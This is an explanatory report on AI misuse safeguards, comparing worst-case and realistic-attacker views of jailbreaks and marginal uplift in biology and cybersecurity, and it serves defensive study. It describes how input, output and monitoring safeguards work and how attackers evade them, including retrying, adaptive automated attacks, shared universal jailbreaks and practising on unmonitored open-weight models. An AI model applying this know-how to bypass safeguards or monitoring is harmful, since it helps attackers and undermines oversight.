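# Realistic attackers, marginal uplift and the worst-case view of AI misuse

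## Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift: what the dispute is about

In AI safety, misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and find flaws in software. These skills are as useful to someone planning an attack as to a vaccine researcher or a security engineer. Companies that offer such models therefore add safeguards, which are measures to prevent the model from giving dangerous help or to keep dangerous users from accessing it. No company has yet built safeguards that withstand every attempt to bypass them, and people who study the problem disagree about how much that matters.

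### How a dangerous request passes through a model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user might work in a vaccine laboratory, or might want to grow the virus and release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, gives such troubleshooting as an example of dual-use help, which can serve good or harmful ends. OpenAI restricts this help for ordinary users.

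In many systems, a request first goes to an input classifier. A classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that checks text and blocks what it rates as dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the company behind Claude, builds one. Staff write down which uses the company prohibits, which it could permit even though they are close to a threat, and which are plainly fine. They then generate artificial examples of each and train the classifier on them.

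An input classifier works only from the text of a request, so it cannot distinguish the vaccine laboratory from the attacker if both type the same question, and an attacker can reword a question until it looks innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the company's remedy, a "safety margin" in which the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Ordinary users are worse off as a result, because a blocked request on Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, goes to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut these switches by about 85% for biology questions, which should help people who only want to understand a symptom or a lab result.

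A request that passes the input check reaches the main model, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. Because the model processes the whole conversation, it can refuse at the tenth message something that looked harmless at the first. How well this works varies enormously between models. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of adversarial prompts with its other safeguards switched off. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Refusal training is also limited because the model usually has little information about who is asking. OpenAI partly makes up for this by applying stricter refusals to accounts it already rates as higher risk.

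An output classifier then checks the reply. Disguising the question helps the attacker less here, because the dangerous content has to appear in the answer. At OpenAI, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks the most dangerous replies. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer partway through for a second check. Anthropic reported that its first generation of such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. A harmful plan split into harmless pieces is harder to catch, and OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

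In the last step, slower monitoring systems review past conversations. Since nobody is waiting for a reply, they can use more computing power and catch more, though too late to withhold the answer. Review can also follow an account over time, and forty questions about a failing virus culture in a month are more concerning than one. When an account crosses certain thresholds, OpenAI sends it to automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, and may then restrict or ban the account. A banned person can try again under another name, and OpenAI asks developers who build products on its models to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

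None of these steps lets the company see what happens offline, such as whether the user has a laboratory or the skill to work in one. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the company cannot apply even the later steps, because users run the model on their own machines.

### Jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. An early example was "Do Anything Now", a passage that users of the first ChatGPT added to a forbidden question to get an answer. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, classes it as a universal jailbreak because the same text worked on almost any subject.

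Most writers now use "universal jailbreak" a little more narrowly, for one technique that works across most questions in a single forbidden domain, such as chemical weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one answer or a few. Universal jailbreaks can be much harder to find than narrow ones. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get eight answers about chemical weapons out of a protected model. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers, and four of them went on to get all eight answers.

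Those participants were working as a red team, a group that a developer employs or pays to attack a system so that the developer can measure and fix its weaknesses. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had a standing offer of $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

None of this yet says whether the answers are any use to an attacker. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. To take invented numbers, suppose a would-be poisoner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with no AI at all, and a 5 in 1,000 chance with a particular model. The uplift is 4 in 1,000. Now suppose that another AI model, free to download, would already have raised the chance to 4 in 1,000. Marginal uplift counts only what the model adds to the attacker's other tools:

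marginal uplift = P(harm, with the baseline tools and the model) − P(harm, with the baseline tools alone)

The baseline is the set of tools and information that the attacker is assumed to have without the model in question, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report used the sorts of tools that attackers had in 2023, so help from more capable AI systems since then counted as added harm. A draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead uses whatever is available on the day of assessment. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. With a moving baseline, models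 can grow more dangerous every year while the marginal uplift of each stays near zero, provided that competing models improve at the same pace.

Any estimate of uplift also needs a threat model, a description of who might attack, by what route, with what resources and with what result. Anthropic's 2025 threat model concerned people with a basic scientific education who try to make and use a weapon capable of mass casualties, and who need dozens of answers from the AI model over weeks or months to do it.

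### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One question about a safeguard is whether any input can defeat it. Another is how often people who want to cause serious harm, and are capable of it, get meaningful help from the model. People often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

Current models are vulnerable to at least narrow jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's team had broken every model it had tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that researchers consistently find ways round the safeguards, but that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any deep-learning model.

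That leaves open how often the failures help anyone do harm. Suppose a hobbyist spends an evening getting a chatbot to explain a reaction that is in any university chemistry textbook, and a trained biologist who intends to start an outbreak gets months of sound guidance from the same chatbot, including advice each time an experiment fails. A test that records only whether the chatbot's filter was broken would score the two alike. But only the biologist has raised the risk, because the hobbyist has no plan to hurt anyone and could have found the explanation in a library.

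When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in 2025, it said they were aimed at long chains of help that go beyond what is possible without language models, not at single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. An attacker also needs the help to be good. In the chemical weapons challenge, the answers that participants extracted usually lacked detail that the model would give without safeguards. This may overstate how much detail is lost through jailbreaking, since participants moved on as soon as an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

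How often attackers get real help is much harder to find out, because it depends on facts about people that testing a model can't reveal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling its riskiest models, commits it to evaluating how likely severe harm is once a model is deployed with its safeguards in place. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that nobody could base a numerical estimate of the risk from AI-assisted weapons on solid real-world statistics.

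Public argument tends to conflate whether a model's safeguards can be broken with whether its help is useful to an attacker. In June 2026, the month a US export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) noted that users had got round the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days of release. That finding is about the first question. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on sensitive topics, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. This definition includes the value of the help, so the two sides can agree on what the model wrote and still disagree about whether it was jailbroken.

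There are three positions in this dispute. On the worst-case view, a safeguard fails if any input defeats it, so a single jailbreak shows that a model is unsafe. On the realistic-attacker view, safety depends on how often likely attackers, given their motives, skills, time and money, would gain marginal uplift. On the determined-attacker view, estimates based on likely attackers give too little weight to the rare person or group with the patience or resources to spend months trying to defeat the safeguards.

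### Why biology and cybersecurity are the test cases

Most of the argument concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks. Models are already strong in both fields, the worst outcomes are very bad, and legitimate researchers need much of the same knowledge. Developers have also put their heaviest safeguards in these fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Davies reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content.

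A biological attack takes a long time to prepare. OpenAI is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting specific to their own work, over many steps. That gives the developer time to close a jailbreak. Anthropic said in a 2025 report that it could often do this within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, soon enough to interrupt a project that needs the model for months. This reasoning would fail if a novice could get a good plan in a few sessions and carry it out without the model, which Anthropic thought less likely but did not rule out.

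A cyberattack can be over before the jailbreak that enabled it is fixed. In a laboratory test, with experts supervising but giving no guidance, OpenAI had Astra attack a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found unknown flaws and built a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An exploit for a web browser took 29 hours, plus 12 more to adapt it to the official release. A jailbreak that lasts two days could therefore be enough for the hacker, though it would be of little use to the biologist. Accordingly, OpenAI gives priority to cyber jailbreaks that attackers can reuse, but it also tracks failures on a single task if they enable an important step towards severe harm.

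Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that there are few real cases to learn from, whereas criminals break into computers every day and investigators can look for signs that they used AI. Testing is also easier in cybersecurity. An exploit either runs or it doesn't, so OpenAI's testers can measure how much skill a jailbroken model keeps by giving it standard hacking tasks. In biology, nobody will make the weapon to find out whether the instructions work, so graders compare written answers with a checklist.

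In cybersecurity, blocking also hinders defenders, who have to find the same flaws as attackers to repair them. Under its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve writing a trial exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. With the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

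## The view that one failure is enough

The worst-case view holds that one successful attack is enough to show that a safeguard has failed. It comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described preventing all unauthorised use of information as "a negative kind of requirement". To show that a system meets it, an engineer has to anticipate every way someone might break in. Testers of the time had got past the protections of many general-purpose systems, and even systems built with security as an important aim had flaws.

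Applied to AI misuse, the argument rests on four claims: attackers choose what they type, they can try again after a failure, other people can copy whatever works, and some of the resulting harm is permanent.

### Choosing inputs and trying again

Engineers usually rate a product by its average performance. A translation program that garbles one sentence in 10,000 is excellent because its users don't go looking for that sentence, but attackers search for the rare inputs that make a system fail. Random testing can easily miss these failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the tester will almost certainly mistake the system for one that never fails.

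Their field was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that people design to make a learned system go wrong, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. One common measure of robustness there is

worst-case loss = average over inputs x of [the largest loss on any x′ that the attacker may substitute for x]

An ordinary test measures the loss on x without searching for the worst x′. With images, researchers can limit the search to small changes. A chatbot accepts almost anything a person can type, so nobody can check every possible input.

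The second claim concerns retries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 in 10,000, an attacker has a 1% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, 9.5% in a thousand, and 63% in ten thousand. After about 46,000 attempts the chance is 99%. An attacker who might not type that many prompts by hand could use a program to send them.

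Real jailbreak attempts fit this formula fairly well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used data from repeated attacks on several companies' models with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the attacker's chance of failing every time shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But averaged over all the requests, it usually shrank much more slowly, because p varies between requests and is tiny for a few of them.

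As an invented example of this effect, suppose half of the requests have p = 1 in 10,000 and the other half 1 in 1,000,000. After 50,000 attempts at each, the attacker has a 99% chance on an easy request and a 5% chance on a hard one, or 52% on average. Putting the average p into the formula would give 92%. Someone who needs one particular answer from the hard half has only the 5% chance, far below both the 52% and the 92%.

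An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly sent a model the same requests. When they counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack eventually succeeded on 100% of the requests. When a second model graded the answers, the figure was 50%. That is still high for an attack that takes no skill, and it means that one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request next time.

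Even without a patient attacker, a widely used model gets many attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers test a model on many orders of magnitude fewer queries than it receives after release, so a failure that never occurred in testing may well occur in use.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

Security researchers put little trust in tests that use a fixed list of old attacks, because attackers can study a defence before they attack it. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, researchers assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works except small, replaceable secrets such as passwords. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence.

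*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no image-classifier defences had been tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, while nearly all new ones had by 2020. The team tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and got round all of them. Most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but they often reused attacks built against other defences.

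Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. They tested twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The team adjusted automated attacks to each defence. These attacks propose an input, score the result and revise the input. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but they let through over 95% of the new ones. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

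The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, but for every task at least one person succeeded, which is what matters on the worst-case view.

These results show that published figures for a defence can be almost worthless once somebody studies that defence. They show less about how hard the attacks would be for a criminal. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how many resources it would take. Their search for attacks on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service need not reveal. They still think filters are worth having, since filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

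Deployed models do better, though adaptation still helps the attacker. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 50,000 attempts using fixed ways of disguising a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. The study's attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on the newer Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on a minor update, Fable 5.1. A developer therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked on one version will work on the next. Nasr and colleagues stress that even if every attack in a test fails, the test can't prove that the defence is unbreakable.

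### Why universal jailbreaks are the hardest case

An attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a new one for each question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* why this matters most for people without training. Novices can't tell a correct laboratory instruction from a wrong one, so they need reliable answers. They also need help at almost every stage, and it must be specific, because general knowledge isn't enough to make an experiment work. A universal jailbreak meets all these needs within its domain, so in effect it turns the model into one without safeguards.

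The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds that the answers its testers extracted with universal jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop the harder jailbreaks.

Here the third claim, about copying, matters most. Someone can use a jailbreak without having the skill to discover it. If people share what they find, n in the retry arithmetic becomes the number of attempts by everyone who is trying, rather than by one attacker, and that includes hobbyists and researchers who mean no harm. After one of them publishes a method that works, p for everybody else may be close to 1.

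There is some evidence that attackers could make substantial progress using components that other people have published. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the components of some successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. CNAS accordingly proposes to grade jailbreaks partly by "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce them. Ratings would range from low for a method known only to one expert team to high for a prompt that anyone can paste from a website.

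The last claim is that some harm is permanent. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a simpler alternative to preventing every breach, which is to make sure the owner finds out when one happens. An army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up a new one. But a developer who discovers and closes a jailbreak can't take back the instructions an attacker already has, and nobody can undo the release of a contagious pathogen.

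### Watching for retries and closing jailbreaks

The retry formula holds only if the attacker can keep going, and the company that hosts a model can see the attempts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of ending the attacker's access. The chance of succeeding before being caught is then

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

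where q is the chance that a failure ends the attacker's access. This comes to about 1%, however patient the attacker is. To get back to 63%, the attacker would need about a hundred separate accounts, so the benefit depends on how well bans work.

Some attacks set off many flags before they succeed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that this happened with an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against strong commercial safeguards. It recommends monitoring batches of requests together, because individual requests are hard to defend against.

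An attacker can avoid some of this scrutiny by practising elsewhere. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on one open-weight model, which no company was monitoring, and then tried them on another. The attacks worked on 15% of the harmful requests. Both models were small and had no separate classifiers, so the figure would probably be lower for a well-protected commercial system. But an attacker can keep retrying on a private copy without losing any accounts.

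Copying has a drawback for attackers too, because a method that thousands of people use is easier for the developer to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observed that most research on defences assumed that the defender moves once and must then withstand every later attack. If attackers have to commit to a method first, the defender has a large advantage because it can train a new model on examples of the attack. A company that hosts its own model can update its defences after each jailbreak it discovers, which it can't do with an open-weight model. But attackers can adapt to those updates. Davies said that his team of attackers at the UK institute had developed more sophisticated methods each time the defenders made progress.

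Gilmer and colleagues complained more broadly that many defence papers assumed rules that no real attacker would follow. Researchers studied image changes too small for a person to see, but someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Carlini and colleagues accepted that such rules match real threats poorly, but replied that a system that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. I think this reasoning is good for showing that a defence is weak, but a developer can't use it to work out which weaknesses criminals are likely to use.

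### What to do if no model can pass

A buyer or regulator can't use a standard that every deployed model fails to decide which model is safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare a model that complies with a harmful request immediately with one that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. A pass-or-fail test with ten attempts rates them as equally unsafe. FAR.AI instead ranked four models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with its own tools. It estimated $58 for Grok 4.5. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to find one. On the worst-case view, those two models can be jailbroken too, and nobody has found out how yet.

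Comparing the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources has as long a history in security as the worst-case standard. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get past a protection its "work factor", and used a four-letter password as an example. Its 456,976 possibilities may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but not against a computer that tries a million a second. They also warned that the calculation often fails, because an attacker may win by finding an error in the protection's implementation, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. Estimates of the price of a jailbreak have the same problem. FAR.AI found that, for some models, an expert attacker could multiply the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

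Defenders of the worst-case standard can accept that no model meets it and argue that, if nobody can make a dangerous capability safe for anonymous public use, the company should restrict who gets it rather than lower the standard. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly recommended that a system deny access unless it has a reason to grant it, because legitimate users who are wrongly refused soon complain, while a wrongly admitted intruder may go unnoticed. A chatbot that is open to everyone and filters dangerous requests does the opposite, since it answers any request the filter fails to recognise as dangerous.

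CNAS lists identity checks and the withdrawal of public access among the possible responses to a serious jailbreak. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was an extreme case of withdrawing access. Such restrictions burden the many users who mean no harm. An approved user may also be the attacker, a possibility that Saltzer and Schroeder considered the biggest complication in protecting a shared computer. An attacker who loses access to one model can try another with weaker safeguards.

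The UK AI Security Institute thinks safeguards can be useful even if they would fail the worst-case standard. The cost of building a model with any given ability tends to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities will probably become widely available eventually. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay this and give governments and companies time to prepare. A jailbreak that takes an expert team to find may shorten that time only slightly, unless the team publishes it.

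## The view that the gain to realistic attackers is what counts

People who take the realistic-attacker view accept that someone will jailbreak almost any model, but they argue that a jailbreak leads to harm only if several other conditions hold. The attacker must intend harm and have the other skills and materials the attack requires, such as a laboratory and experience of growing viruses. The model's help must be correct, continue for the whole project, and be something the attacker could not have got elsewhere. The attacker must also succeed before anyone, from the developer to the police, stops them.

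A jailbreak supplies only part of this chain. It gets answers out of the model, but it doesn't make them correct or give the attacker a laboratory. If any other link is missing, the model has added nothing to the harm, even if its filter failed completely. When several links are each unlikely, having all of them is even less likely, though how much less depends on whether one link makes another more likely.

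### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a general version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They pointed out that a model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. A phishing email might contain an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to, and not in the email itself. An attacker therefore doesn't need a jailbreak to get a phishing email written, and a developer could be sure of preventing it only by stopping the model from writing emails.

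Narayanan and Kapoor thought biology was similar. Information on creating pathogens was already on the internet, and the hard parts were getting raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They accepted that AI might help with these steps too, but they thought most of the attacker's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so the model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to rule out helping a terrorist.

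They concluded that most defences belong at the point where an attacker uses the model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also wanted red teams to look for newly possible attacks early enough for others to prepare, instead of testing whether anyone can misuse a model, since someone always can.

Cullen (2024) objected to the blanket claim in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some protections belong in the model and that finding the best place for each takes case-by-case judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves made an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

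I think biological weapons are a harder case for their position than phishing, because no defence against a virus is as easy to deploy as a spam filter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) treats even a modest increase in risk from such weapons as a high priority, citing the difficulty of building robust defences and the possible lack of early warning.

### The marginal-risk framework

Narayanan and Kapoor also worked with 23 other researchers on a method for estimating what a model adds to existing dangers. They designed it for open-weight models, but the same steps apply to any model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and applies it to two examples, as things stood in early 2024.

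| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers working alone, in small groups or for states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the existing risk | Attackers already had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
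| Describe existing defences | Defenders ran similar tools and paid outsiders to report flaws | Platforms could remove images, but the software was everywhere |
| Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, including from models adapted to depict one person |
| Judge how easily society can respond | Models could strengthen defenders' tools | Nobody could recall the models, though platforms could limit the spread of images |
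| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders would keep better access to the best tools | People would go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low in the first case and considerable in the second, so the method doesn't always favour the developer. The chain is short for fake sexual images because many people have the motive, the software takes little skill to use, and an image does harm as soon as someone shares it.

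The group also assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps out. They stressed that an incomplete study wasn't necessarily wrong, but that on its own it couldn't show that open models had increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' assessment of software flaws needs redoing. In 2024 they knew of no attacker who had used an open model this way, and they assumed that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Two years later OpenAI's Astra, which is not an open model, was building working exploits within hours. This isn't a reason to abandon such assessments, because Kapoor and colleagues had expected the risk to change with models' abilities.

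They also acknowledged that the framework can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. This is a serious gap from the worst-case point of view, because an attacker may use a method that no analyst anticipated.

### What attackers can afford

Security researchers had already studied why attacks that are technically possible often don't happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why most internet users seemed to escape harm each year despite weak security. They argued that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get a criminal into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

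Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argued against requiring everyone to block every attack. Even if there were two million cybercriminals, two billion internet users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users can't each be facing an attacker who never gives up.

A criminal who has to work on each victim individually also needs to find the few who are worth the trouble. Let d be the fraction of people whom the attack would work on profitably, and T the fraction of attacks that must succeed for the criminal to break even. When d is small, the criminal needs

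(share of profitable targets selected) / (share of unprofitable targets selected) ≥ T / d

Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a profitable target and 1 attack in 20 must succeed. The share of profitable targets that a criminal attacks must then be at least 500 times the share of other people attacked. In a population of a million, a criminal who wants to reach 50 of the 100 profitable targets can attack only about 950 of the other 999,900 people. Herley put the equivalent ratio for mammograms at about 14.5, after decades of medical research.

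Even a successful break-in may earn the attacker little. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password also has to recruit someone to pass the money on irreversibly. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

This supports the realistic-attacker view for ordinary cybercrime, but Herley limited the argument to attackers who want money. A person who wants to kill people doesn't need to make a profit, and Herley thought that blocking every attack was appropriate in "high-assurance" settings. Protection against mass-casualty weapons could well be one of those settings.

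AI also changes the cost of attacks. Herley considered phishing tailored to one person hard to scale because someone has to research each victim. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small tests that language models could write persuasive tailored emails from public information. If a model does the research cheaply, some attacks that used to lose money will become profitable, so the same economics that explained the lack of attacks in 2011 could now predict more of them.

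Machine-learning researchers made a related complaint about their own field. Some had warned in several papers that an attacker could make small changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any weather. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows them down. They also noted that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if attackers have little to gain from evading it.

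*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), by a team from universities and industry, examined three industrial case studies. Much of the research on attacks relies on gradients, which are calculations that show how to change an input to push a model towards a mistake. The team reported that real attackers mostly use simple tactics and urged researchers to include costs in their threat models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to carry them out.

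Victims can't report attacks they never noticed, so the absence of evidence is weaker support than it may seem. Jailbreaks also matter even if attackers prefer simple tactics, because pasting a published prompt into a chatbot is about as simple as an attack can be. If attackers do whatever is easiest, developers should worry most about jailbreaks that anyone can find, copy and reuse.

### How developers adopted the view

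Anthropic built its 2025 protections to defend against universal jailbreaks. Its policy required it to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that made them much more dangerous than other available tools did. Anthropic said the new measures were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks, although they might stop some.

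Anthropic considered and rejected a stricter standard that would have required it to guard against every path to harm or make its safeguards 100% effective. It judged that the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits and could divert effort from other work on reducing risk. Instead, it would identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in them. When it made the original commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it set out to change that.

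In its February 2026 report, the company still assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore ranks jailbreaks by how universal they are within the dangerous domain and how well they preserve the model's ability to give specific, detailed and correct answers. A jailbreak that works only briefly, or makes the model much less competent, worries the company less because it would be of little help to a novice on a long project.

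According to the report, the most likely threat is a stranger using a published universal jailbreak, and attackers are less likely to discover one themselves or buy one secretly. A seller would have to find customers who wouldn't report the method to Anthropic, which was offering up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The buyer would also risk detection.

OpenAI also measures danger by what a model adds. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. One is that the risk is "net new", which roughly means that existing tools couldn't already produce the harm. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the company's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningfully more help towards making a known threat than unlimited use of the tools available in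 2021 would.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to Astra when it gave less weight to a single dangerous answer than to repeated troubleshooting. In May 2026 it confirmed that it still based its approach to the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

### How strong each link is

Few people try to commit mass murder with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's February report describes past terrorist attacks with them as rare and their casualties as limited. But some people do seek AI's help with this. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If an AI system has enough users, even a tiny proportion who intend harm can be a significant number of people.

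The need for other skills and materials is a substantial barrier in biology. Specialists whom Anthropic consulted said the work demands a lot of knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often depends on one or more bottleneck steps. In cybersecurity, the only other requirement may be a computer.

Even in biology, a model might partly supply the missing skill. Experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is, meaning the practical ability to turn theory into results. If troubleshooting advice can replace some of it, an attacker with a good jailbreak will also be more likely to have the necessary skills, and an analyst who treats the jailbreak and the skills as independent will underestimate the risk.

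Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge gives some support to the claim that an attacker would need correct, sustained help. The four people who got all eight answers each spent an estimated 33 hours or more on it, with an average of 50. An automated grader told participants their scores, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real novice would have no such grader and might follow a wrong answer for weeks.

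The assumption that attackers need the model for months is less certain. Anthropic admits that it has no confident view on how likely a single session is to be enough. It expects its classifiers to help even then, because they are also meant to block brief requests and because many jailbreaks seem to make answers worse. But it says it is less confident in that protection, and its evidence about worse answers comes from limited testing.

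This matters for how the company ranks jailbreaks. If one session is enough, a narrow jailbreak that works for an afternoon could be as useful to an attacker as a universal one. The assumption may also become less accurate as models improve, since a better model can give more of the necessary guidance in one conversation. Anthropic says it monitors for changes in how long an attacker needs access.

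Whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere depends on what the model is compared with, and the answer has probably changed since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information was readily available. In an Anthropic trial of Claude Opus 4, people using the model without safeguards wrote much better weapons plans than people with only the internet, though every plan still had critical failures. Anthropic is still unsure how far such results apply to a real project lasting months.

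The evidence on whether attackers can be stopped in time is mixed. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against its stronger protections that had become publicly available since their launch in May 2025. However, it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that testers found privately. It had also put less emphasis on reviewing past conversations, because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen such reviews as a notable potential advantage of closed models.

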